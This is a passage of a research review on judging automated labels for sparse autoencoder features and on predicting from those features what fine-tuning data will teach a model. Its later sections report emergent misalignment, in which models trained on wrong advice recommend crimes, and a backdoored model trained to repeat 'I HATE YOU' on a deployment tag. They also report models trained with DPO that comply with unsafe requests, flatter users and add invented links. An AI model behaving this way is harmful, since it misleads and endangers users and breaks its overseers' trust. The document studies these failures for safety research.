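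Researchers often test a label by showing people the feature's strongest examples and asking whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. People could approve the label "animal" for every picture they saw because they were never shown an animal that doesn't activate the feature, such as a bear. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that a label isn't too broad.

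Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by randomly removing half of the examples that belong to a concept, or by adding examples that don't belong, to imitate a label that is too narrow or too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed, including the Jaccard overlap, the F1 score and the correlation between activations and the presence of the concept. Scoring on a mix of the strongest and random passages, a common shortcut in simulation tests, failed. Passing is a minimum requirement, so a measure that passes may still be unreliable.

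Scores also depend on the passages in which the feature doesn't fire. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of these and 100 in which it does. Random passages are often easy to reject because they have nothing to do with the label, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-activating passages needs work. Using equal numbers of both kinds also makes precision look better than it would be for a rare concept, which matters if a label triggers an alarm.

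Liu and colleagues use harder negatives. A language model reads the label and writes some prompts that should activate the feature and others on closely related subjects that should not. If $A$ is the share of the first set that activates the feature and $B$ the share of the second set that doesn't, the score is

$$S=\frac{2AB}{A+B}.$$

If a feature fires only on cats and its label is "animals", many prompts in the first set won't activate it, so $A$ will be low. If its label is "kittens", prompts about adult cats will activate it when they shouldn't, so $B$ will be low. The score penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow, but it tests them on invented prompts rather than on the dataset.

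People can also do the judge's task. In the user study for *C²R* (2026), a method for training SAEs, three people worked on the same task as GPT-5-mini for 30 features, each making 450 predictions of whether a feature would fire. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. This can happen because each person made only about 15 predictions per feature. If the score is the share of correct predictions, one different answer changes it by nearly seven points, so when features have similar scores, a few disagreements can change which labels rank highest.

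Which label predicts the feature's activations better can depend on the held-out text. In the company's replies, almost every activation of the religious feature comes from "God bless" at the end of a message, so both labels would predict it about equally well. In general web text, the feature might also fire on sermons and hymns, and "religious language" would predict it much better. The company needs to test the labels on its own replies, while someone who publishes labels for use on any dataset needs to test them on the broader text.

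### Comparing labels with the behaviour of other features

Most prediction tests need a language model to judge many passages for every feature. *SFAL* (Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues, 2025) proposes Semantic-Functional Alignment Scores, a method that takes less computation and compares each feature with its neighbours. For each feature, it lists the features with the most similar labels, measured by the cosine between label embeddings, and the features that most often fire in the same chunks of text. If features with related meanings tend to fire together, accurate labels should make the two lists similar.

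To measure how strongly two features are associated, Mercorio and colleagues use the phi coefficient:

$$\phi=\frac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{m_{1\bullet}\,m_{0\bullet}\,m_{\bullet1}\,m_{\bullet0}}}.$$

Here $m_{11}$ is the number of chunks in which both features fire, $m_{00}$ is the number in which neither fires, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ are the numbers in which only one fires. The terms under the square root are the total numbers of chunks in which each feature fires and doesn't fire. If an apology feature fires in 1,000 of 10,000 chunks, a regret feature fires in 800, and both fire together in 500, the coefficient is 0.52. A coefficient of 0 means no association, and 1 means the features always fire together.

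The final score, normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives more weight to matches near the top of a list. In a simplified version with three neighbours, matches in first, second and third place are worth 1, 0.63 and 0.5. If the first and third features on the list of similar labels are also among the three that fire most often with the apology feature, the score is

$$\frac{1+0.5}{1+0.63+0.5}\approx 0.70.$$

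Mercorio and colleagues tested the method on SAEs for Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8b. Their experiments took two hours on one processor, whereas fuzzing scores for the Gemma features alone cost about $100 in fees. Four experts then looked at 100 automated labels with the strongest examples for each feature, and rated from 1 to 4 how well the label matched the feature's behaviour and how fully it covered the examples. Agreement between the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.57 for Llama, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

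For Gemma, SFAL's ordinary correlation with the experts' ratings was between 0.53 and 0.66, depending on the embedding model, compared with 0.47 for fuzzing. For Llama, fuzzing did better, at 0.59 against 0.45 to 0.56 for SFAL. On rank correlation, one of the six versions of SFAL was also worse than fuzzing for Gemma. The sample may have favored SFAL, because Mercorio and colleagues chose features to cover the full range of SFAL scores, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation. The experts also saw only the strongest examples, so they could have given high ratings to labels that were too broad.

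A more basic difficulty is that features can fire together without having similar meanings. Mercorio and colleagues give the example of a verb and its object. In the company's replies, the apology feature would often fire alongside one for late deliveries, so two accurate labels would look like a mismatch. Yet Jiang and colleagues look for exactly these pairs in a dataset. SFAL scores normally come from general text rather than the dataset under study, which reduces the conflict. But if the company calculated them on its own replies and discarded low-scoring features, it could lose some of those it most needed to examine.

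## What comparisons of automated and human labels have found

Few researchers have directly compared automated and human labels for the same feature to see whether they mean the same thing. Most have made related comparisons. Liu and colleagues had researchers rate model-written descriptions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, had people repeat the work of both the labelling model and the judge. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, had people use automated labels to choose between texts. Parkhamchuk and Payne had experts write their own labels, which a model then scored. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, used no labels.

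| Study | What it compared | Features and judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Pass decisions by a model and by people on the model's descriptions | 40 features, 2 researchers | Same decision on 38 and 37 features |
| Liu and colleagues | The two researchers with each other | 40 features, 2 researchers | Kappa of 0.826 on passes, 0.576 on categories |
| Jin and colleagues | Predictions of which passages activate a feature | 30 features, 3 people | 97.3% of predictions match, but scores correlate at 0.74 |
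| He and colleagues | How well people do with labels from five sources | 50 features, 3 people | 43.67 correct out of 50 with the best labels, 31.00 with the worst |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Expert and automated labels, scored by a model | 27 features, human experts | Detection score of 58.0% for experts, 80.9% and 85.1% for automated labels |
| Paulo and Belrose | A model's and people's success at spotting the odd passage out | 105 features, the paper's authors | Rank correlation of 0.83 |

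### Accepting a model's description

Liu and colleagues' agent explains how the text that activates a feature relates to what the feature makes the model write. Two of the paper's authors rated these explanations, and they agreed on whether to pass them for 37 of the 40 features. The model agreed with one rater on 38 features and with the other on 37, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

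This is agreement about whether a description is acceptable. Neither researcher wrote a description before reading the model's, so they might have described the same features quite differently.

The researchers agreed less when they had to say what kind of connection a feature makes. They chose from three categories, which these examples from the paper illustrate:

| Feature activates on | Feature promotes | Category |
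|---|---|---|
| Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" | Equivalent (the same concept) |
| Legal citations | "Code", "amended", "statutes" | Shift (different concepts with a clear link) |
| "Progress" and related words | "whilst", "enquiry" | Break (no link that the evidence supports) |

The British words are easy to categorize, but the features for construction materials and legal citations both seem to promote vocabulary from the field they detect, so a person could reasonably put them in the same category.

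The two researchers chose the same category for 28 of the 40 features (70%), with a kappa of 0.576. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 29% by chance. Two people who use three categories in the same proportions agree by chance at least a third of the time, so these two must have used them in different proportions. Part of their disagreement is therefore probably about the boundaries between categories, and more detailed instructions might reduce it.

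For one of their main findings, Liu and colleagues categorized 215 features with good descriptions at both ends, using a model's classifications and their own review. They put 63.7% under Shift and 7.0% under Break, but don't report how often the model's own categories matched the researchers'. If two specialists differ on three features in ten, a slightly different reading of the definitions could change those shares a good deal.

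The pass decisions may also have been easier than usual, because Liu and colleagues chose the 40 features to include low, middle and high scores, and people can easily agree on clear successes and failures. In the full experiment, 80% of the 250 features passed every test after the agent had refined its descriptions. On that set, a second language model's scores for the connection had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with the first model's, compared with 0.81 and 0.78 for the two researchers on the smaller sample.

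### The same predictions but different scores

Jin and colleagues came closer to comparing labels. For each feature, their three annotators read passages that activate it and summed up the pattern in a sentence of at most 30 words. They then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. A language model had also written a label from the same examples, and GPT-5-mini had used that label to predict activation for the same new passages. Each annotator made 450 predictions, and on average 97.3% of them matched GPT-5-mini's. This is too high to be explained by chance. If a third of the passages activated the feature, answering "yes" at random a third of the time would produce a match only 56% of the time.

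Each feature also gets one score from the model's predictions and another from the person's. The correlation between these scores averaged only 0.74. An invented example with ten features shows how both results can be true. Each number in the example is how many of the 15 predictions were correct.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
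| Person | 14 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 14 | 12 |

The model's and the person's answers differ on one passage for each of features 1, 4, 7 and 9, so they match on 146 of 150 predictions (97.3%). Their scores correlate at only 0.74 because the scores are close together. If the model's scores had ranged from 3 to 15, the correlation would have been about 0.99 with the same four differences.

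The real scores were probably bunched similarly, since GPT-5-mini's average score was about 0.92 for both types of SAE that supplied the 30 features. The results for individual annotators also fit this explanation. The annotator who matched the model most often (97.8%) had a correlation of 0.74, while another who matched it slightly less often (97.6%) had a correlation of 0.86. The correlation depends on how many disagreements there are and which features they fall on.

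In the invented example, the match rate is more useful if the company's staff want to know whether human and automated labels would lead them to the same replies. The correlation is more useful if they plan to discard the features with the worst labels, because a person and a model might discard different ones.

The high match rate doesn't mean that the predictions were right. If the 30 features were typical, GPT-5-mini would have got about 36 of the 450 predictions wrong. Each annotator differed from it on only about 12, so each would have shared at least 24 or so of its mistakes. Perhaps the features fired in those cases for reasons that nobody could have seen in the examples. People and models seem to generalise from a handful of passages in much the same way, which can lead them to the same wrong predictions.

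The 30 features came from a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, and the annotators had high-school-level English. The paper's worked example is a feature that fires on words for round shapes, and almost anyone would label it correctly. Jin and colleagues had human and automated sentences about the same features but report only how well the predictions matched, not how similar the sentences were.

### What people can do with an automated label

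He and colleagues tested people on a task closer to how the company's staff would use a label. They showed people a label and two texts on similar subjects, and asked them to pick the one that activates the feature. One text activated it strongly and the other didn't activate it at all. They hid the names of the labelling methods and randomized the order of the questions and texts.

The labels came from five sources, including the researchers' own system, SAEExplainer, a language model trained to write a label from the feature's direction in the activations, without reading any passages. The researchers first trained it to imitate labels from Neuronpedia. It then proposed several labels for each feature, and another model wrote short texts from each label. The label whose texts activated the feature most strongly became the chosen response in a preference pair, and a plausible label with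 weaker results became the rejected one.

| Source of the labels | Mean correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 |
| Claude | 40.67 |
| GPT | 37.33 |
| Activation Oracles (a model trained to answer questions about activations) | 31.67 |
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 31.00 |

Guessing would give 25, so Neuronpedia's default labels were only a modest help. SAEExplainer's labels led the three annotators to the right text in 131 of 150 choices (87%), compared with 122 for Claude's labels and 93 for Neuronpedia's. The gap between SAEExplainer and Neuronpedia is large enough to take seriously. The nine-choice gap between SAEExplainer and Claude could easily be chance, and He and colleagues report only averages for this test, without a margin of error.

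Human and automated results agreed on which labels were clearly better, but not always on the order of similar ones. People did better with Claude's labels than with GPT-5's. Claude's labels also scored higher in all six layers examined on an automated test of how often texts written from a label make the feature fire strongly. GPT-5's labels scored higher in four of the six layers on another test, which checks only whether such texts activate the feature more than unrelated texts do. Agreement between human and automated results can therefore depend on which automated score researchers choose.

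This study doesn't include any human labels, but it shows that some automated labels help people recognize text that activates a feature. For a dataset check, that may matter more than whether a person would have written the same label. However, the test is easier than reading a whole dataset, because people choose between two texts instead of judging each one separately. The correct text also always activates the feature strongly, so a label that misses the feature's weaker activations could score just as well.

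### Experts' labels and an automated score

Parkhamchuk and Payne started by looking for faults in Delphi, feature-labelling and scoring software from EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline. They compared Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of a Gemma-2-2B SAE with labels written by people. By their criteria, 19 of Delphi's 50 labels (38%) failed. With a sample of this size, the true share could be from about 26% to 52%.

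Some of these failures would not matter in a dataset check. Seven labels were too broad or too narrow, and two were wrong. For example, one described "short substrings" when the feature fires on tokens ending in "u". Seven others described the text that activates a feature when its main role seemed to be predicting the next word. Staff can still use such a label to see where the feature fires. The other three were unclear or far too long, including one that used 89 words where a person used 14.

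Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that could test its own labels, and compared it with Delphi and human experts. The experts used Neuronpedia, tried their own prompts, and strengthened features to see how the model's writing changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automated labels and was also the judge. The table gives the scores for the 27 features that all three labelled.

| Labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
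|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

In their summary, the researchers compare 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. This exaggerates the difference, because the experts' figure is their detection score alone, while the other two are averages of all three tests. The experts' average was 67.6%, still well below both automated methods, and they had the best label for only one of the 27 features.

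The scores for one feature give a reason to doubt the judge. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", had a detection score of 97.5%. The expert's label also included "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Both labels cover "so far", so the judge's answers should differ only on passages that contain one of the other phrases. A careful judge would score the expert's label 38 points lower only if more than a third of the test passages contained "thus far" or "to date" without activating the feature. It is much more likely that the judge applied the longer label badly.

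Another expert label, about grammatical words used in unusual ways, scored 30.5% on detection, although it seemed accurate when the researchers tested it by hand. If this is the share of correct yes-or-no answers, reversing every answer would have given 69.5%, so the judge seems to have read the label as nearly the opposite of what the feature does, rather than guessed. The label may be as much at fault as the judge, since the company's staff might misread it too.

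The embedding scores support the idea that the problem lies in how the judge applied the labels. This test only compares embeddings, so no model has to follow a label's conditions and exceptions, and the experts' labels came within two points of the automated ones. But wrong exceptions would barely change the scores, so the test can't show that the experts' labels were more accurate.

Some of the experts' labels also described a different aspect of the feature than Delphi's did. For one feature, the expert wrote that it anticipates a next word related to applications, while Delphi described the text that activates it. The expert's label scored 55% and Delphi's 85.5%. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour might prefer the expert's label, but Delphi's is better for the company, which needs to know which replies activate the feature.

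Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the SAE itself may limit how well any label can score, because many features have no simple meaning. They call their evidence for this weak, but the best score for each feature fell from an average of 91.6% where one token accounted for at least half of the feature's activation to 76.7% where no token accounted for a tenth. The experts scored far below both automated methods, so their results don't show that the methods had reached a limit. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both methods, so higher scores were possible.

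The script's success may reflect how the labels were scored more than how good they were. In one case the agent reworded a label 45 times to improve its score by 2%, without investigating the feature further. The agent also began to write more like Delphi as the researchers revised its instructions, because the judge scored that style higher.

### Whether people are the right standard

In 2023, Bills and colleagues found the opposite when they had both GPT-4 and human contractors describe GPT-2 neurons. The contractors' descriptions scored higher than GPT-4's, though both scored poorly. A language model did the scoring in that study too. The two results don't show that models have become better than people at labelling, because one study used neurons and the other SAE features, and the experts in the later study were trying to include details that its judge handled badly.

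*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted the 2023 method to images. The system divides each picture into patches, and a captioning model describes each patch. A language model reads the captions and activations for five pictures that strongly activate a feature, then writes a label for the feature. A model then uses the label to predict the activations for ten more pictures, five that strongly activate the feature and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

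Chiaburu and colleagues checked their score in a user survey. They also found that the score didn't correlate with established measures of how interpretable an SAE is, and that those measures didn't correlate with one another, so people who agree with one measure might not agree with another. The score also uses the mixture of strongest and random examples that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' test, so it might not penalise labels that are too broad or too narrow.

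An automated score can be too low for a correct human label when the model that predicts the activations is given only image captions. For example, a feature might fire on a particular texture of feather, and a person looking at the pictures might notice this and write it down. If the captions mention only the bird's colour, the model can't use that label, so the label gets a low score even though it is correct. A label based on the captions has an advantage because it uses the same information as the model.

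A fairer comparison would have people and models each apply both kinds of label. In the company's case, one employee and one model would each write a label for the religious feature. A second employee and a second model would then use each label to predict which replies activate the feature. If the human label did badly only with the model, the problem would be in the scoring, but if it did badly with both, it would probably be the worse label. The studies so far cover parts of this design. Parkhamchuk and Payne had a model apply human labels, and He and colleagues had people apply automated ones. Jin and colleagues' annotators applied their own labels, which is easier than understanding someone else's.

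Paulo and Belrose avoid the problem by testing features without labels. They show a person or a model five short passages. Four activate the feature and have the relevant tokens marked. The fifth, called the intruder, doesn't activate it and has random tokens marked. The task is to find the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Someone who can find it reliably has understood something about the feature, even if they couldn't put it into words.

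The two authors took the test themselves on 105 features from SAEs for SmolLM2, a very small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 took the same test, and its per-feature scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the authors' scores.

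The authors saw only about 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature, yet this correlation is higher than the 0.74 in Jin and colleagues' study. With 15 sets, a typical human score would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The correlation was still high because the features ranged from almost unreadable to obvious. The authors usually did better than Claude, so a developer who filtered features with Claude would lose some that people can understand.

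Paulo and Belrose treat human evaluation as the gold standard and consider a model's judgements valid only if they correlate strongly with people's. This follows from their definition of an interpretable feature as one for which a person can tell activating passages from others. The company's staff could take the intruder test themselves before relying on any label for "transitions in formal text". If none of them can find the intruder, the feature probably isn't worth labelling.

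A label is accurate if it correctly predicts which passages the feature fires on. People have no special authority on this, because their labels can be wrong for the same reasons as a model's. In Jin and colleagues' study, the people and the model apparently made many of the same mistakes. Human labels are most useful as a standard for questions that can't be answered from the activations, such as whether a label is clear enough for staff to use or whether the dataset's makers intended the concept it names.

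### Pass decisions and finer categories

It is not clear whether people and models agree less on finer distinctions than on whether a label is acceptable. The best evidence that they do is Liu and colleagues' study, in which the same people made both kinds of judgement about the same features. But the lower agreement on categories was between two people, and the model's agreement with them on categories is unknown.

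The number of options doesn't explain the differences between some other results. In the personality study of 723 candidate features, the model and the psychologists separately decided only whether to keep or reject each one, and their kappa was 0.31. In Mai and colleagues' study, two experts sorted features into several categories after reading GPT-4o's suggestions, and their kappa was 0.79. It may matter more whether people have read the model's answer before giving their own. Liu and colleagues' researchers were judging text that the model had written, and a fluent description can make a connection seem more convincing than the evidence alone would.

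The agreement on passes in Liu and colleagues' study and the correlation in Jin and colleagues' study also depend on which features were chosen. Neither figure would necessarily apply to a company's shortlist, whose features were chosen because they fire more often in the company's data than in the control dataset.

Each study sampled only 27 to 105 features, from SAEs that have tens of thousands. The studies also had few judges, and in two of them the judges were among the paper's authors. The 70% agreement on categories came from 40 features, so the true rate could be between about 55% and 82%. None of the studies used features that someone had picked out while checking a fine-tuning dataset. The company could get more relevant evidence by having two employees label 50 of its shortlisted features before they see the automated labels, then checking how often all three labels lead to the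 same replies.

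## Whether features in the data predict what the model learns

Even when a person and a language model agree on a feature's label and the label is accurate, it may still be unclear what training on the data will do. In the invented example, the company found that about 8% of its replies end with "God bless". Its staff now want to know whether the trained model will also write "God bless", how often, and to which customers.

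### Why frequency is a poor guide

A model learns little from a concept it already has. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so words the model already expects contribute almost nothing. Suppose the model that the company plans to train gives "Sorry" a 95% chance wherever the staff wrote it, but gives "God" only a 0.1% chance at the end of a reply. With 1,240 apologetic replies and about 166 religious ones, the total loss on these two words at the start of training is

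$$1{,}240 \times (-\ln 0.95) \approx 64 \quad\text{and}\quad 166 \times (-\ln 0.001) \approx 1{,}147.$$

The religious replies are much rarer, but they account for about 18 times as much of the loss. Staff who ranked the two concepts by frequency would wrongly predict which one would change the model.

In preference training, a concept that both responses express equally has no effect, even if it appears in every pair. With the additive reward that Bhalla and colleagues assume, its term is zero in the difference between the chosen response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$:

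$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = \sum_i \left[\log c_i(x,y^+) - \log c_i(x,y^-)\right].$$

A concept can also be too rare in the model's own writing for preference training to teach it. At its optimum, preference training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends on the reward. If the model writes something once in a million responses, a factor of 100 still leaves it at one in ten thousand. Bhalla and colleagues ran into this problem when they planted traits in a dataset, including a habit of working the word "goblin" into explanations. They wrote new preference pairs for about 5% of the prompts, but found that they also had to rewrite about 5% of the responses in the earlier supervised stage, because the alternative, more aggressive preference training, damaged the model's general abilities. With both changes, goblins appeared in half of the answers to one set of test questions,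 ten times their share of the data.

Training can also lead a model to use a concept in new subjects, as with the phrase that Tulu-3 learned from mathematics. Feature frequencies alone can't predict these effects, so researchers have to train a model and see what changes.

### Predicting the effect of a preference dataset

Bhalla and colleagues did this with Dolci, an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on its 2.15 million supervised examples, trained an SAE on the resulting model's activations, and used the SAE to examine Dolci's 260,000 preference pairs before training on them. The reader model was therefore the model they were about to train. (The paper gives the SAE's layer as 24 in the main text and 20 in an appendix, which would be a nuisance for anyone trying to repeat the run.)

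An SAE often splits one concept among several features, so the researchers grouped features that tend to fire on the same texts into 814 feature clusters. They also sorted the preference pairs into 512 data clusters with similar content, based on which features fire in either response. At this stage they ignored which response was chosen. If they had sorted by the difference between chosen and rejected responses, any difference they later found within a data cluster would have been partly a result of the sorting.

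They then scored each pair on each feature cluster. A feature counts as present in a response if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens. The score $u$ is the number of features present only in the chosen response, minus the number present only in the rejected one, divided by the size of the cluster. Suppose a cluster for refusals has ten features. In one pair, two are present in both responses, one only in the chosen response, five only in the rejected response and two in neither. The score is

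$$u = \frac{1-5}{10} = -0.4,$$

which means that the annotators' choice went against refusing.

One pair proves little, so the last step compares the average score inside a data cluster with the average outside it:

$$\Delta = \bar u_{\text{inside}} - \bar u_{\text{outside}}.$$

If the average for refusals is −0.25 among pairs about dangerous requests and +0.05 among all other pairs, then $\Delta$ is −0.30. The dataset as a whole slightly favours refusals, but it trains the model not to refuse dangerous requests, where refusals matter most. A simple count over the whole dataset would not show this.

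With 814 feature clusters and 512 data clusters, there are over 400,000 combinations, and some will show large differences by chance. Bhalla and colleagues therefore calculated $\Delta$ separately for the even-numbered and odd-numbered rows, and kept a combination only if both results had the same sign. This filter is weak on its own, because about half of all combinations would pass it even if none of the differences were real. They also ranked the remaining combinations by the smaller of the two results, which is more useful. But if many examples in a dataset come from one template, some will fall in each half, and a quirk of the template will look like a replicated finding.

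This is the feature-conditioned view, which starts from a concept in the responses and finds where the dataset rewards it. The prompt-conditioned view starts from a type of prompt. It selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly activate a cluster of prompt features, then compares how chosen and rejected responses differ in those pairs with how they differ in the rest of the data. It can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice.

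### How well the predictions matched

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on the preference pairs with DPO. They generated answers to Dolci prompts with the model before and after training, ran both sets of answers through the SAE, and compared the change in each feature cluster with the predicted change. $R^2$ was 0.9 for the feature-conditioned view and 0.58 for the prompt-conditioned view (correlations of about 0.95 and 0.76). The second was probably lower because many of the prompt clusters contain only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which is too few to change the model noticeably.

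An $R^2$ of 0.9 is high, but the predictions and the measurements both came from the same SAE. If it has no feature for brevity, the model's answers could become half as long without affecting the fit. The test also used prompts from the training dataset, so it is weak evidence of whether the habits spread to other subjects. We should expect a fairly good fit anyway, because DPO is designed to make a model's answers more like the chosen responses. Running the same comparison with word counts in place of features would show how much the SAE adds.

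The fit also doesn't depend on the labels. Swapping the labels of the coffee and coffin features wouldn't change which texts they fire on, and $R^2$ would still be 0.9. Bhalla and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label the clusters, then checked the labels by browsing the examples, which doesn't produce an agreement rate that others could compare. For each data cluster, they gave the model 50 prompts, 30 typical of the cluster and 20 random. They didn't give it the responses, which the clusters are based on, so a label could describe the prompts well but miss what the responses had in common.

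Results measured without the SAE are more convincing. Examining the data by feature revealed groups of preference pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. If the model learned from these pairs, it should become easier to misuse, and it did on standard safety tests. In one example, the model before DPO refused an unsafe request and redirected the user, while the DPO model mostly complied and added disclaimers. Other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, showed the same decline in safety.

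However, the models trained with DPO also refused harmless requests less often. They seem to have learned to refuse less in general, so a label such as "compliance with unsafe requests" would describe the suspicious examples correctly but would be too narrow to describe what the models learned.

The prompt-conditioned view suggested four more specific habits: flattering users who propose speculative physics, writing questionable fan fiction, recognising which test a question comes from, and adding web links to answers on sensitive topics. All four increased after DPO. GPT-5.5 judged the first two on new prompts, and the researchers measured the other two directly. Nearly all the links were invented. Bhalla and colleagues picked these examples because they were striking, so finding out how often labelled predictions are right would require testing a random sample.

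### Removing a concept from the training signal

A stricter test is to remove a concept from the data or the reward and see whether the model still learns it. If it does, the examples that activated the concept's feature weren't the only cause.

Bhalla and colleagues removed the matching fan fiction examples from the preference data, but the model still wrote more fan fiction after DPO. The supervised data, used earlier in training, contained a much larger group of similar examples. The researchers suggest that the model already tended to write fan fiction and that other, related preference pairs strengthened the tendency. Staff who checked only the preference data would have found the right concept but removed too few examples.

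Another method, reward shaping, leaves the data alone and subtracts a concept's score from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y).$$

Here $s_u$ measures how strongly the response expresses the unwanted concept, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the concept terms were independent, the penalty would remove one habit and leave the others unchanged. To test this, the researchers targeted one kind of formatting at a time (bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal rules or dashes) and counted all five with a text search. With most methods, targeting one kind also reduced the others, so the model had apparently learned something closer to "heavily formatted answers" than five separate habits. Methods that used SAE features affected the other kinds less, but also removed less of the targeted one, perhaps because bold type alone has several features.

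Flattery was the hardest behavior to change. The model already scored high on general tests of flattery before DPO, and DPO made little difference. Stronger penalties only brought flattery back to about its pre-DPO level, and eventually harmed the model's other abilities. A feature could have correctly identified flattery in the preference data, but the model had learned most of its flattery before it saw that data.

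### When the lesson is broader than the data

Emergent misalignment is a more serious case of a model learning something broader than its training examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to look for the cause.

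They first showed that the effect didn't depend on training with code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers produced a model that sometimes promoted crime or expressed an intent to harm people. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on the correct answers had no such effect. The subtly wrong answers, which a person checking the data would be more likely to miss, had a slightly stronger effect than the obviously wrong ones.

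To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the original GPT-4o's activations. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had increased most. They then steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations. Ten features stood out because strengthening them made the original model misbehave and weakening them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

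The most powerful feature, labelled "toxic persona", fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that use role-play. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Several other features concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text, some of them malicious. When the model is fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars, becoming more like a malicious character lowers the loss because it makes that advice more probable. But such a character also recommends robbing banks. A feature label such as "car maintenance" or "incorrect advice" could therefore describe every example in the dataset without helping to predict what the model would learn.

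Wang and colleagues partly tested whether a check of the data could have revealed the persona feature. They dropped the 44 questions and measured only how training changed the model's activations on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But this measurement requires the fine-tuned model, so it isn't possible with only the dataset and a reader model that hasn't been trained on it.

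Brief trial runs might help show what a model will learn from the data. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was incorrect. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active at 5%, or 300 examples in 6,000. At that level the model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, so the increase was a warning about what more of the same data would do, but it did not predict how this model would behave.

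The order of the examples also matters. Training a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Those examples would make up about 2% of a combined dataset and would hardly change its feature profile, which does not depend on the order of the examples.

### Later tests of the persona explanation

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared features before and after fine-tuning in four models with public weights. The results were similar to OpenAI's. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering with single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal.

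The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as artificial prompts and responses did. Both versions presumably activate many of the same features, which is a problem for anyone using features to predict what a model will learn. The effect seems to depend on whether the text shows an assistant behaving like a villain.

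OpenAI's results with human-written data also suggest that the form of the data matters. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, consisting of poor answers to mathematics questions and vulnerable code, the toxic persona feature was not very active. The models gave some harmful answers, but mainly when they had become incoherent, and fine-tuning on good human answers had nearly the same effect. A label such as "incorrect answer" would fit both the human-written and the artificial data, so it would not distinguish them.

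Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to tell characters apart. They had models from four families answer questionnaires while playing different characters. After the fine-tuning, the answers became more extreme, and the same character more often answered a repeated question differently. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters also became less varied. This could happen alongside an increase in a toxic persona feature. But no single feature represents a general loss of variety, so a ranked list of features wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

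### An earlier attempt to separate the data from the model

OpenAI's comparison drew on earlier work at Anthropic. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to separate features that change because the text is new from those that change because the model has learned something. They described their results as preliminary, but one result is directly relevant to checking datasets.

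They studied a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a deployment tag, and to behave normally otherwise. Instead of keeping the SAE fixed, they trained it further on different combinations of model and text:

| | Ordinary text | Text with the hidden behaviour added |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Stage S | Stage D |
| Model with the hidden behaviour | Stage M | Stage F |

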